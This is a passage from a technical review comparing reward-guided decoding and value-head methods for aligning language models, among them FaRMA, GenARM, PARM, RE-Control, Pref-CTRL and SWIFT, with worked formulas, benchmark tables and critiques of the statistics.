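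Their example against Controlled Decoding has two prefixes. After A, the generator writes endings worth 6 or −6 with equal chance. After B, it always writes an ending worth 4. The average is 0 for A and 4 for B, so Controlled Decoding favours B. FaRMA favours A because its target for A is 6.

The right choice depends on the guidance strength. Under the exact rule from the first section, a prefix's value is (1/β) · log of the average of exp(β · r). At β = 1, this gives 5.31 for A, so FaRMA's choice of A is correct. At β = 0.1, it gives 1.70 for A, so Controlled Decoding's choice of B is correct. Under the usual objective, a value function has to depend on the generator, although Rashid and colleagues say it shouldn't, because the generator's probabilities determine how far the decoder must depart from π to reach the good ending. The maximum ignores those probabilities, so an ending that the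 generator would write once in a million attempts counts as much as a likely one.

The proof that FaRMA never undervalues a prefix of the best answer also assumes unlimited data. With limited data, taking the maximum over the whole vocabulary tends to select tokens whose scores are too high by chance. ILQL needed its conservatism term for this reason, and FaRMA's two losses contain nothing similar.

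### FaRMA's results

The summarisation experiments used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as both the generator and the starting point for the reward model, and the dialogue experiments used Pythia 2.8B for both. CARDS, one of the baselines, generates short segments and uses an ordinary reward model to accept or reject them.

| Method | Reward, summaries | Minutes for 100 | Reward, dialogue | Minutes for 50 |
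|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.98 | 2 | 1.18 | 2 |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 32 | 1.41 | 26 |
| PARGS | 1.56 | 31 | 1.63 | 31 |
| Controlled Decoding | 1.15 | 29 | 1.24 | 27 |
| CARDS | 1.73 | 17 | 1.92 | 20 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 5 | 1.80 | 5 |
| FaRMA, half-size reward model | – | – | 1.41 | 3 |
| DPO (generator fine-tuned) | 2.08 | 2 | 1.73 | 2 |
| PPO (generator fine-tuned) | 2.05 | 2 | 1.92 | 2 |

The standard errors are between 0.12 and 0.22, so FaRMA's lead over ARGS on summaries is fairly convincing, but its lead over PARGS in dialogue could be chance. A third test used Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback, a set of instructions with rated answers. FaRMA scored −1.20, ARGS −1.35 and the unguided model −1.62, with wider error ranges than in the first two tests.

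GPT-4's judgements were less decisive. Rashid and colleagues describe FaRMA's win rates as competitive with the other guided methods and acknowledge that DPO and PPO performed well. One of the published summaries shows why reward alone is not enough. A woman writes that she always has to suggest plans to her boyfriend, but FaRMA's summary says both that she always initiates them and that he is more likely to. ARGS, Controlled Decoding and DPO made much the same mistake, while PPO got it right.

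The comparison also leaves out best-of-N. Rashid and colleagues skipped it because CARDS had beaten it in earlier work, but in their 2024 experiments best-of-10 did far better than PARGS on dialogue. CARDS does better with a stricter acceptance threshold, reaching 2.60 on summaries in 78 minutes. FaRMA is the better choice when time is short, but a user who can wait may get higher rewards from other methods.

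### A language model as the reward

GenARM starts from a different formula. It writes the reward of an answer as a sum of log-probabilities from a second language model, π_r:

r(x, y) = Σ_t log π_r( y_t | x, y_1…t−1 )

This gives every token its own reward, and one pass through π_r returns the rewards for the whole vocabulary. Training uses the usual preference loss on finished answers, with the sums in place of ordinary scores:

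−log σ( β_r · log π_r(w | x) − β_r · log π_r(l | x) )

Here w is the preferred answer, l the other one, and β_r a training setting separate from the guidance strength. The decoder then uses

p(v | s) ∝ π(v | s) · π_r(v | s)^β

The paper writes the exponent as 1/β. If the generator gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and π_r gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the new probabilities at β = 1 are about 0.30, 0.64 and 0.06.

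The loss still compares only finished answers, but the formula rules out the silent reward model from the earlier example. The next-token probabilities in π_r must sum to 1 at every step, so its probabilities for complete answers determine its probabilities for each next token. The token rewards are therefore no longer arbitrary, given unlimited data.

Xu and colleagues also prove that the formula doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. For any reward r, subtracting log Σ_z exp(r(x, z)), where z runs over all possible answers, gives the logarithm of a probability distribution, as GenARM requires. The subtracted amount depends only on the prompt, so it changes neither the comparison between two answers nor the optimal distribution p. They conclude that GenARM can guide a generator to any distribution that a conventional reward model can.

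That conclusion holds for the distribution over complete answers, but choosing one token at a time is still an approximation. In the ideal case (leaving out β_r), π_r(v | s) is proportional to the sum of exp(r) over all endings after v, whereas the exact rule weights each ending by how likely the generator is to write it. Suppose token A has two possible endings, one with reward 0 that the generator writes 99 per cent of the time and one with reward 3 that it writes 1 per cent of the time, while both endings after token B have reward 1. At β = 1, GenARM's ideal π_r favours A by a factor of 3.9, while the exact rule favours B by a factor of 2.3.

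The decoding rule can also sharpen the generator's distribution. If π_r were a copy of the generator with no preference training, β = 1 would square the generator's probabilities, which is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. In the main experiment, π_r started as a copy of the generator, so some of GenARM's improvement over plain sampling might come from this sharpening. Sampling from the unguided generator at a temperature of 0.5 would be a useful control.

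### GenARM's win rates and speed

Xu and colleagues used the same fine-tuned LLaMA-7B generator as the ARGS experiments and trained π_r from it with LoRA adapters. GPT-4 compared answers to 300 HH-RLHF prompts.

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM against ARGS | 65.3% | 8.2% | 26.4% |
| GenARM against CARDS | 54.7% | 5.2% | 40.1% |
| GenARM against DPO | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% |
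| ARGS against DPO | 24.4% | 4.9% | 70.7% |

The paper gives error ranges below 0.6 points, but with 300 prompts the sampling error on each figure is closer to 3 points. GenARM and DPO are therefore statistically tied, while the advantage over ARGS is too large to be explained by sampling error.

GenARM was only slightly faster than ARGS, taking 7.28 seconds to write 128 tokens compared with 7.74, even though ARGS scored ten candidates per token. FaRMA was about six times as fast as ARGS. The difference probably comes from how the two groups ran ARGS. It took about 0.32 seconds per token with 1-billion-parameter models in the FaRMA experiments, but 0.06 seconds with 7-billion-parameter models in the GenARM experiments. The hardware differed, but a smaller model should not be five times slower, so the FaRMA baselines probably didn't score their candidates in parallel or reuse stored results.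 One call per token may save hardly any time compared with an ARGS decoder that does both.

### A small reward model guiding a large generator

A GenARM reward model can guide a larger generator as long as the two share a vocabulary. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model, π_r, on UltraFeedback and used it with Tulu 2 generators of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They compared the answers with those of the plain 7B model on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.

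GenARM beat ARGS and best-of-16 at every size. It also beat DPO at 7B and almost matched it at 13B. At 70B it achieved more than 70 per cent of the improvement that DPO got by fine-tuning the large model itself.

This result is weaker when the opponent is GPT-4. At 70B, GenARM achieved a little over 60 per cent of DPO's improvement on win rates corrected for answer length, and 50 per cent on raw win rates. On the length-corrected measure, best-of-16 beat both GenARM and the 70B DPO model. Xu and colleagues think the correction favours best-of-16 because its answers are much shorter than GPT-4's, and they note that GenARM wins when GPT-4 is not the opponent. Their explanation is plausible, but the ranking of the two methods still depends on the opponent. GenARM's advantage in computation is clearer, since best-of-16 requires the 70B model to write sixteen answers.

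### Several preferences at once

Users may want different balances between preferences such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Like Controlled Decoding, GenARM combines separate scorers, one for each preference. It raises each scorer's probabilities to that preference's weight and multiplies the results, so k preferences require k reward-model passes per token.

*PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces these with one reward model that takes the user's preference weights as an input. LoRA normally adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a frozen weight matrix. PARM places a small square matrix W between them and computes part of W from the preference weights, so a new balance changes only a few numbers in each layer. For thin matrices of rank r, W allows r² independent combinations, compared with r for plain LoRA. Training on all preferences together also lets the model learn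 the trade-offs between them, which separately trained models can't do. Lin and colleagues report that PARM matches the requested balance more closely than GenARM and uses less compute. They used a 7B reward model to guide a 65B generator. *UniARM* (2026) continues this work, also with a single reward model.

### Whether vocabulary-wide scores need more data

Like DIRECTOR's classifier, a one-pass model has to score the whole vocabulary after training on only one next token per position. Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) guide decoding with small V-style value models in *MAVIS*. They suspect that predicting a value for every token makes training much harder when data are limited, but they don't test this in isolation.

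The most direct evidence is in *Q♯* (2025), which trains a 1-billion-parameter value model to guide larger Llama models on mathematics problems. With other settings equal, the V-style version solved 82.3 per cent of validation problems on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, and the Q-style version solved 81.4 per cent. On the harder MATH problems, the figures were 67.4 and 66.4 per cent. Both gaps favour the V-style model, but differences of about one point could be chance on validation sets of this kind. *Q♯* suggests that a V-style model does better because it performs more computation for each candidate, which differs from Carleton and colleagues' explanation.

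The results from earlier sections are mixed. Han and colleagues' Q-style model performed worse than their V-style one. RAD-Q nearly matched RAD at moderate guidance strengths, but it had two million labelled comments to learn from. FaRMA beat several V-style methods, but it used a different loss, so its success doesn't isolate the effect of scoring all tokens at once.

Carleton and colleagues' own comparison with PARM is no more conclusive. Their method reached 36 per cent more reward for helpfulness and 22 per cent more for harmlessness when each was the only goal. But they trained it on scores from the same reward models that later graded it, whereas PARM learned from preference labels. With equal weights on both goals, a separate language model preferred their method's answers in 52 per cent of 200 comparisons, which is effectively a tie.

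So the objection is probably right that there is a penalty, but it looks modest when the scorer is a full language model. GenARM starts from a trained language model, which already has sensible probabilities for every token, and its softmax connects all the outputs, so raising the probability of one token lowers the others. A new linear head with random weights has neither advantage. It could get both by starting as a copy of the generator's output layer and using GenARM's loss. A better test would be to train Q-style and V-style models on increasing amounts of the same data and see whether the gap closes.

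### What the second model still costs

Xu and colleagues' conventional 7B reward model has 6.61 billion parameters, and the GenARM version has 6.74 billion. The extra parameters, about 131 million, are in GenARM's larger output layer, which is the same size as the linear head in the first section's LLaMA example. A head on the generator would need only that layer, while GenARM also needs the other 6.6 billion parameters.

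Running a reward model as large as the language model roughly doubles the computation per token. At 16-bit precision, the weights of a second 7B model take up about 13 gigabytes. The reward model also has to process the prompt and store its own attention keys and values, which take up about half a megabyte per token for LLaMA-7B, or 1 gigabyte for a 2,048-token prompt. The elapsed time need not double, because both models process the same prefix and can run in parallel on separate processors, but that requires extra hardware.

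A smaller reward model makes guided decoding faster but sometimes lowers quality. In the FaRMA dialogue test, halving the reward model's size cut the time from 5 minutes to 3, while the unguided generator took 2. The improvement in reward fell from 0.62 to 0.23, although the error ranges are wide.

For a 70B generator, a 7B reward model adds only about 10 per cent to the computation, so a head could save little, as with RAD-Q. A head could save a much larger share when the generator is small or the reward model has to be about as large as the generator.

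## Editing hidden states with a learned value function (RE-Control and Pref-CTRL)

*Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong, Wang et al., NeurIPS 2024) presents RE-Control, which trains a shallow network on the frozen generator's last hidden state to predict the score that a reward model will give the finished answer. RE-Control needs no second language model during generation.

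Such a network is a V-style scorer, so comparing 20 candidate tokens with it would take 20 trunk passes. RE-Control avoids those passes by shifting the hidden state in the direction that raises the predicted reward, instead of scoring candidates. The ordinary output layer then turns the shifted state into token probabilities. Pref-CTRL, a 2026 successor, keeps this procedure but trains the network differently.

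### Training the value network

The idea comes from control theory, where a controller nudges a system at each time step to increase a later reward. Here the system is the generator, and the reward is for the finished answer. Its state consists of the last hidden state, h, and the attention keys and values stored for earlier tokens.

Training takes four steps:

1. The generator writes one answer to each training prompt, without any edits.
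2. The reward model scores the finished answer.
3. The procedure saves the last hidden state at every token position.
4. Training fits the value network V to the saved states.

The loss for one answer is

Σ_t ( V(h_t) − target_t )²

where

target_t = V(h_{t+1}) if the answer is unfinished

target_t = r(x, y) at the last token

The rule is a sampled form of the Bellman equation, which relates successive values. CD-Q also uses this equation, but it averages over all next tokens, while RE-Control uses only the token in the recorded answer. This makes RE-Control's targets noisier, but the generator doesn't have to compute a hidden state for every alternative token.

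Kong and colleagues used 161,000 training prompts from HH-RLHF and 349,000 from SHP. In *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) object to the time and storage this takes. If every SHP answer had 128 tokens, the hidden states would fill about 366 gigabytes at 16-bit precision.

As in Value Augmented Sampling, the value function is trained on answers from the unguided generator, so its estimates are slightly wrong once guidance begins. The usual remedy in control theory is to re-estimate the values with the edits applied, and repeat. Kong and colleagues stop after one round to stay close to the original generator, and leave further rounds to future work.

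### The update rule

At each token, the edit u starts at zero. The procedure then repeats this update n times:

u ← u + α · ∇V(h + u)

The gradient ∇V is a vector of d numbers that gives the direction in which V rises fastest, and α is the step size. After the last update, the output layer computes the logits from h + u instead of h.

For example, take d = 2 and two tokens, A and B, whose rows in the output layer are (1, 0) and (0, 1). With h = (1, 0.5), the logits are 1 and 0.5, and B has a probability of 38 per cent. Suppose the gradient stays at (−0.2, 0.4). Five updates with α = 0.5 give u = (−0.5, 1), so the logits become 0.5 and 1.5. B's probability rises to 73 per cent, and the predicted reward rises by 0.5.

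The gradient of V with respect to h passes only through the value network, because that network takes h as its direct input. It skips the trunk, which has already computed h, and the output layer, which runs afterwards. If RE-Control edited an earlier layer while V still took the last layer's hidden state as input, the gradient would have to pass back through every trunk layer in between.

The edit also affects later positions only through the chosen token, because those positions attend to the stored keys and values, which RE-Control does not change in these experiments.

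In terms of token scores, the edit adds w_v · u to the logit of token v, where w_v is that token's row in the output layer. After a single update, the addition is

α · ( w_v · ∇V(h) )

One gradient therefore gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, as a Q-style head does, with α as the guidance strength. If V were linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere, and each token's bonus would be the same for every prefix. Because V has hidden layers, the bonus can depend on the prefix.

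### Whether the gradient favours better tokens

In theory, it does. Suppose V received the full state, with the stored keys and values held fixed while h varied. Its value would be the average of V(s, v) over the next token, and its gradient would be

Σ_v π(v | s) · ( V(s, v) − V(s) ) · w_v

The edit moves the state towards the output-layer rows of tokens with above-average value and away from the rows of tokens with below-average value. A small step in this direction raises the expected reward.

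But the network in the experiments receives only h, and in the training data each h comes with the prefix that produced it. Suppose polite questions earn higher rewards regardless of the generator's answer. The network can then learn to give high values to hidden states that contain signs of a polite question. At decoding, part of the edit will strengthen those signs. This can't make the user's question more polite, but it may change the next token.

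Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the theory requires the full state, but report that h alone works well enough. A direct check would compare w_v · ∇V(h) with the value the network assigns to the real hidden state after token v.

### Limits on the edit

The stated objective subtracts a penalty from the expected reward:

E[r] − λ · Σ_t ‖u_t‖²

Here ‖u_t‖ is the length of the edit at token t. Kanai and colleagues relate such a penalty to KL divergence. If random noise with variance σ² is added to the hidden states, shifting its centre by u_t at each token gives a KL divergence of Σ_t ‖u_t‖² / (2σ²) nats.

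Kong and colleagues keep α and n small instead of computing this penalty during decoding. This limits the edit's length to α · n · G if the gradient's length never exceeds G, but they set no fixed maximum. They choose α and n on 1,000 held-out prompts by maximising the sum of average reward, diversity and coherence. Diversity is high when an answer rarely repeats phrases, and coherence measures how close the answer's meaning is to the prompt's. Both normally lie between 0 and 1, so the sum penalises a total collapse of the text but barely changes with a small loss of quality.

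### Thirty-four million parameters, used many times

Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, give the layer sizes of the three-layer network as 4,096 → 4,096 → 4,096 → 1. With biases, the parameter count is:

- first layer: 4,096 × 4,096 + 4,096 = 16,781,312
- second layer: 16,781,312
- third layer: 4,096 + 1 = 4,097

The total is 33,566,721 parameters, or about 0.5% of a 7-billion-parameter generator. Most of the RE-Control experiments used a two-layer version, which has about 16.8 million parameters when d = 4,096.

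The updates take more computation than one might expect from the network's size. Each update runs the network forwards and then backwards to the input, which takes about 67 million multiplications for three layers. The updates also have to run one after another, because each starts from the result of the last. The table shows the published settings and the computation they imply.

| Experiment | Layers | α | n | Multiplications per token | Added decoding time |
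|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Control, Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | 3 | 0.5 | 30 | 2.0 billion | 42% |
| RE-Control, Falcon-7B, HH-RLHF | 2 | 0.2 | 200 | about 7 billion | 188% |
| RE-Control, Vicuna-7B, SHP | 2 | 1.0 | 50 | 1.7 billion | 62% |
| RE-Control, Llama-3-8B, SHP | 2 | 1.0 | 30 | 1.0 billion | 62% |
| Pref-CTRL, HH-RLHF | 3 | 0.5 | 100 | 6.7 billion | – |
| Pref-CTRL, SHP | 3 | 1.0 | 100 | 6.7 billion | – |

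One pass through LLaMA 7B takes about 6.4 billion multiplications. With 100 or 200 updates, the small network therefore needs about as much computation per token as the generator. The linear Q-style head from the first section needs only 131 million multiplications. RE-Control still doesn't need memory for a second language model, and it runs faster if fewer updates are enough.

### RE-Control's results

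The four experiments used generators already trained to follow instructions. The reward model for HH-RLHF was built on LLaMA-7B, and the one for SHP was UltraRM, which has 13 billion parameters. Answers had at most 128 tokens. The win rate is the share of prompts for which GPT-4 rated the generated answer above the dataset's human-preferred answer.

Kong and colleagues also tested a baseline that uses their value network to score tokens instead of editing hidden states. It runs the trunk for each of ten candidate tokens and adds the predicted reward to the token's score. This is the most informative comparison because both methods use the same trained head.

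| Test | Method | Reward | Win rate | Diversity | Coherence | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, HH-RLHF | Unguided | 5.894 | 57.6% | 0.816 | 0.568 | 0.60 |
| | ARGS | 5.458 | 72.3% | 0.806 | 0.608 | 47.43 |
| | Same head, scoring tokens | 6.105 | 74.6% | 0.805 | 0.576 | 32.13 |
| | RE-Control | 6.214 | 75.6% | 0.824 | 0.579 | 0.85 |
| Falcon, HH-RLHF | Unguided | 3.439 | 42.3% | 0.705 | 0.613 | 0.67 |
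| | Same head, scoring tokens | 4.397 | 49.6% | 0.648 | 0.575 | 48.13 |
| | RE-Control | 3.512 | 58.0% | 0.699 | 0.615 | 1.93 |
| Vicuna, SHP | Unguided | −5.68 | 40.3% | 0.845 | 0.657 | 0.13 |
| | ARGS | −5.65 | 55.6% | 0.845 | 0.655 | 22.16 |
| | Same head, scoring tokens | −5.62 | 41.0% | 0.838 | 0.660 | 14.15 |
| | RE-Control | −5.38 | 58.0% | 0.849 | 0.652 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3, SHP | Unguided | −4.64 | 56.3% | 0.878 | 0.672 | 0.13 |
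| | Same head, scoring tokens | −4.41 | 64.0% | 0.862 | 0.685 | 12.16 |
| | RE-Control | −4.39 | 71.0% | 0.883 | 0.669 | 0.21 |

Editing did at least as well as token scoring in three of the four tests and took a small fraction of the time. On Falcon, token scoring raised the reward by 0.96 and editing by 0.07, yet GPT-4 preferred the edited answers. In the June 2024 preprint, Kong and colleagues suspected that token scoring had over-optimised the reward, which would fit its lower diversity and coherence. Their head also worked on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where Controlled Decoding with a hidden-state head failed in the 2026 test. The two studies used different reward models, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

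Kong and colleagues give no error ranges because repeating the experiments would have taken too much compute. The HH-RLHF win rates come from 300 prompts, so each has a sampling error of nearly 3 points, and the one-point lead over token scoring on Vicuna means little. ARGS may have been poorly tuned, since it lowered the reward on the same test even though it adds that reward to each token's score.

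A short instruction to give helpful, detailed and polite answers also performs well compared with RE-Control. It raised the reward more than RE-Control did on Falcon, to 4.010, and on Vicuna with SHP, to −4.83. But RE-Control had the higher win rate in all four tests, and combining the two gave the highest win rates, between 62.6 and 80.3 per cent. It makes sense to try the instruction first and then check how much the edits add.

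Editing the hidden state at each token did better than adding one fixed vector throughout the answer. Kong and colleagues obtained that vector by fitting a linear predictor of reward to the prompt's hidden state. On Vicuna with HH-RLHF, adding the fixed vector raised the reward by only 0.013, compared with 0.32 for RE-Control.

The difference in speed is partly due to the software, because RE-Control processed 32 prompts at a time while the code for ARGS and token scoring processed one. In a fairer test without batching, where each method had about 155 minutes, RE-Control had a win rate of 75 per cent and ARGS 62 per cent.

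Kong and colleagues also fine-tuned Vicuna with LoRA adapters. On HH-RLHF, the average reward was 6.048 with DPO, 6.089 with PPO and 6.214 with RE-Control. In the preprint, they said RE-Control outperformed fine-tuning. In the published version, they call it a competitive alternative and recommend fine-tuning to users who need fast answers, since the computation for fine-tuning happens during training.

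They applied the networks trained on HH-RLHF to HarmfulQA, a set of harmful questions. With the instruction added to every method, RE-Control had the highest win rate on both Vicuna and Falcon.

### What Pref-CTRL adds

The HH-RLHF and SHP datasets contain pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. RE-Control uses only the prompts from these datasets and trains its value network on the scores of single generated answers. Ashrafi and colleagues argue that this wastes the comparisons, so they add two losses.

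The margin loss is the Bradley–Terry loss applied to the value network:

−log σ( V(h_pref) − V(h_rej) )

Here h_pref and h_rej are the generator's last hidden states after reading the preferred and the rejected answer. The regularising loss compares the preferred answer with the one the generator wrote:

( V(h_gen) − V(h_pref) )²

Suppose the network scores the preferred answer 1.2, the rejected answer 0.7 and the generated answer 0.9. The margin loss is then 0.47 and the regularising loss is 0.09. Training minimises the sum of these two losses and RE-Control's original loss.

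The margin loss depends only on differences between values, so by itself it could keep pushing the values of the preferred and rejected answers further apart. The regularising loss pulls the preferred answer's value towards the generated answer's value, which is trained to match an actual reward. Ashrafi and colleagues intend this to prevent over-optimisation, but it also pulls the two values together when the generated answer is much worse than the preferred one. Both new losses use only finished answers, so they influence the values of unfinished text indirectly, through the network's shared weights and the original loss.

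The experiments used Vicuna-7B and Hermes-3, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1. UltraRM supplied the rewards, and three language models compared answers of up to 256 tokens with the human-preferred answers. Each cell below gives the result for RE-Control first, then for Pref-CTRL with both losses.

| Test | Average reward | Win rate, Llama-3.3-70B | Win rate, DeepSeek-R1 70B | Win rate, GPT-5.1 |
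|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, SHP | −2.652 → −2.454 | 66.8 → 73.5% | 66.7 → 70.0% | 53.5 → 53.7% |
| Hermes-3, SHP | −2.303 → −2.166 | 79.8 → 80.4% | 74.8 → 76.4% | 60.9 → 61.4% |
| Vicuna, HH-RLHF | −5.408 → −5.288 | 81.9 → 82.9% | 85.4 → 85.6% | 73.3 → 74.6% |
| Hermes-3, HH-RLHF | −4.321 → −4.268 | 85.5 → 85.7% | 84.0 → 84.3% | 73.1 → 73.6% |

Every figure improves, but most of the gains are tiny. Ashrafi and colleagues mark all but the 0.6-point gain on Hermes-3 with SHP as statistically significant. With 1,000 test prompts, a 0.2-point gain is a net change of two prompts, too few to be significant unless the test used the judges' raw scores. The clearest gain is on Vicuna with SHP, but there was almost no difference there with GPT-5.1 as the judge.

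Pref-CTRL's two losses seem to work only together. With the margin loss alone, its win rates as judged by GPT-5.1 were lower than RE-Control's in three of the four tests. With the regularising loss alone, the reward on Vicuna with SHP fell to −2.884.

DPO fine-tuning had a higher win rate than Pref-CTRL in ten of the twelve comparisons and a higher win rate than RE-Control in eleven. This casts doubt on the earlier result that RE-Control matches fine-tuning. The main results also leave out the unguided generators, so they don't show how much either editing method helps.

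On HH-RLHF with Hermes-3, Pref-CTRL beat best-of-N under all three judges, by 0.4, 5.4 and 1.5 points. Ashrafi and colleagues don't state N, which makes the result hard to interpret. Conditional activation steering, which adds a steering vector only when the input meets a condition, did slightly better than Pref-CTRL under two of the judges.

Results outside the training data are consistent with the main ones. Ashrafi and colleagues tested the value networks, without retraining, on PKU-SafeRLHF (safety questions) and Nectar (ranked answers from many models).

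| Training data | Test data | Win rate, Llama-3.3-70B | Win rate, DeepSeek-R1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | PKU-SafeRLHF | 81.0 → 83.0% | 73.0 → 75.0% |
| HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.0 → 80.0% | 65.0 → 67.0% |
| HH-RLHF | Nectar | 30.7 → 32.3% | 33.7 → 35.7% |

Pref-CTRL is ahead by about two points in all six comparisons. This is some evidence that the benefit of the preference losses carries over to new prompts, though the comparisons are not independent because they share prompts.

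### States that no text produces

When a decoder scores candidate tokens, the value network sees only hidden states that the trunk computed from actual text, however unusual. After editing, a hidden state may be one that no prefix could produce. The value network was trained only on states computed from text, so its training doesn't ensure that its predictions are correct for other states.

Gradient ascent makes this problem worse because it searches for states with high predicted values, including values that are high by mistake. The first update uses the gradient at a real state, but each later one depends on how the value network behaves further from that state. Token scoring with a top-k limit chooses only among tokens to which the generator already assigns high probability, whereas an edit changes the logits of the whole vocabulary, so a large edit can make a nonsensical token the most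 probable.

Kong and colleagues observed the effect when they varied the settings on Vicuna. Larger steps raised the reward up to a point, then lowered it. With more updates, the reward rose, fell and rose again, while diversity and coherence dropped almost to zero. The high rewards for such text show that the reward model, too, was unreliable on these answers. The win rate also eventually fell as the number of updates grew, so giving RE-Control more time doesn't reliably improve it.

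Ashrafi and colleagues found that the reward was less sensitive to α and n with Pref-CTRL on Hermes-3. It peaked near α = 0.5 and n = 100 and changed little around that point. They still list having to tune both settings for each kind of data as a limitation.

Learning the edit before decoding is one way to reduce the risk. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) places RE-Control in a wider family of methods that change hidden states. Several of these learn steering vectors or low-rank changes in advance, so they don't follow a value network's gradient at every token and can't exploit its errors during decoding.

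Kanai and colleagues instead remove the value network. Their method adds random noise to the last hidden states, generates a batch of full answers and scores them with the real reward model. It then moves the centre of the noise towards the edits that led to high rewards, repeats the process and returns the best answer. Without any training, this gave higher rewards than RE-Control, but it generates many answers where RE-Control generates one. It also beat best-of-N for the same number of answers, so editing the last hidden state can raise the reward when the real reward model guides the edits.

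## Ranking finished answers with a linear head on hidden states

RE-Control's value network can go wrong because editing creates hidden states that no text produces. A head that only ranks finished answers avoids this problem. In best-of-N sampling, the generator writes N answers without interference, and the head picks one in place of the reward model. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this design with a linear head called SWIFT. They kept the generator frozen and trained only the head, using whether each answer was correct, not a reward model's scores.

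### Reading correctness from hidden states

Guo and colleagues first checked whether a linear method can tell right answers from wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved problems from MATH, and they analysed each layer separately:

1. They averaged the layer's hidden states over all the tokens in an answer, which gave one vector of 4,096 numbers.
2. Principal component analysis reduced this vector to 50 numbers, keeping the directions in which the averages vary most.
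3. Linear discriminant analysis found the weighted sum of those 50 numbers that best separates right answers from wrong ones.

They used 3,000 instances and always tested on held-out data. Accuracy was about 80 per cent at every layer. In their later tests, this generator solved 47.2 per cent of MATH problems with a single answer, so always guessing "wrong" would be only about 53 per cent accurate.

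However, a classifier can score well here by recognising hard questions. Suppose the generator gets 90 per cent of easy questions right and 10 per cent of hard ones. A classifier that detects only difficulty would be 90 per cent accurate, but it could not rank the candidates in best-of-N, because they all answer the same question. The result at the earliest layers makes this a real concern, because those layers mostly represent the words themselves. The best-of-N results are therefore better evidence than the 80 per cent figure.

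### The head

SWIFT reads every layer at every token. For token t, it joins the hidden states of all L layers into one long vector h_t of L × d numbers and computes two weighted sums:

r_t = w_r · h_t + b_r

g_t = σ( w_g · h_t + b_g )

Here r_t is the token's reward and g_t is a gate between 0 and 1 that sets how much the token counts. Each layer has its own weights, so r_t is a sum of contributions from all the layers. The answer's score is the weighted average

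R = Σ_t g_t · r_t / Σ_t g_t

For example, three tokens with rewards of 2, −1 and 4 and gates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give R = 3.3, whereas a plain average would give 1.67.

The loss treats σ(R) as the probability that the answer is correct. It is −log σ(R) for a correct answer and −log(1 − σ(R)) for an incorrect one. With R = 3.3, the loss is 0.04 if the answer is correct and 3.34 if it is incorrect.

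Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers plus an embedding layer, so h_t has 33 × 4,096 = 135,168 numbers. The head has two sets of weights and two biases, for a total of 270,338 parameters. A linear Q-style head on the same generator would have about 1,900 times as many, because the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens.

For each dataset and generator, Guo and colleagues trained a new head on 6,000 questions with eight sampled answers each, holding back a fifth of the data to decide when to stop training. A program produced the labels by comparing the final answers with the reference answers.

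On MATH, removing the gate lowered the average accuracy from 57.5 to 54.8 per cent. Using only layers 16, 24, 28 and 32 of Llama-3.1-8B gave an average of 74.5 per cent on three mathematics datasets, compared with 74.6 for all layers. A pairwise loss, which compares a right answer with a wrong one, gave 57.0 per cent on MATH. If both answers in a pair address the same question, the question's difficulty largely cancels out of this loss, so the similar accuracy suggests that the head learns more than difficulty.

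### Accuracy against full reward models

The baselines were six open reward models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned one of them, Eurus-7B, with LoRA adapters on the same questions and answers used to train SWIFT. The table shows the percentage of 500 MATH problems solved. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model was the best of the six on this dataset.

| Generator | One answer | Scorer | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
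|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0 | SWIFT | 49.8 | 54.6 | 53.6 |
| | | Skywork | 43.8 | 48.4 | 48.8 |
| | | Eurus, fine-tuned | 42.2 | 47.0 | 46.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | SWIFT | 55.4 | 59.4 | 62.6 |
| | | Skywork | 52.2 | 52.4 | 53.4 |
| | | Eurus, fine-tuned | 51.8 | 53.0 | 50.2 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.0 | SWIFT | 57.8 | 61.6 | 62.8 |
| | | Skywork | 56.8 | 59.0 | 61.6 |
| | | Eurus, fine-tuned | 54.8 | 57.2 | 57.2 |

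The next table averages over the three generators and the three values of N.

| Dataset | SWIFT | Best reward model without fine-tuning | Eurus, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 57.5 | 52.9 | 51.1 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 89.0 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| AQuA-RAT (multiple-choice algebra) | 72.8 | 70.2 | 67.9 |
| Imbue (code comprehension) | 71.7 | 62.4 | 63.7 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.8 | 73.8 | 77.8 |

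aster2024, in *SWIFT*, the official code release for the KDD 2026 version of the paper, gives the lead over the original Eurus on MATH as 12.7 per cent. This is a relative figure. The averages are 57.5 and 51.0 per cent, a gap of 6.5 points.

SWIFT has an advantage over the reward models that weren't fine-tuned, because it was trained on answers from the same dataset and generator used in the evaluation. Fine-tuned Eurus is the fairer comparison, and SWIFT's lead over it ranges from 0.6 points on GSM8K to 8 on code comprehension. More thorough fine-tuning might narrow the gap, since the Eurus adapters had a rank of only 4. Each accuracy in the first table has a sampling error of about 2 points.

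A more serious gap is that the 2025 version compares SWIFT only with other reward models, not with majority voting, which returns the most common final answer among the N. Majority voting needs no scorer or training and is often hard to beat on math problems.

### What the head saves

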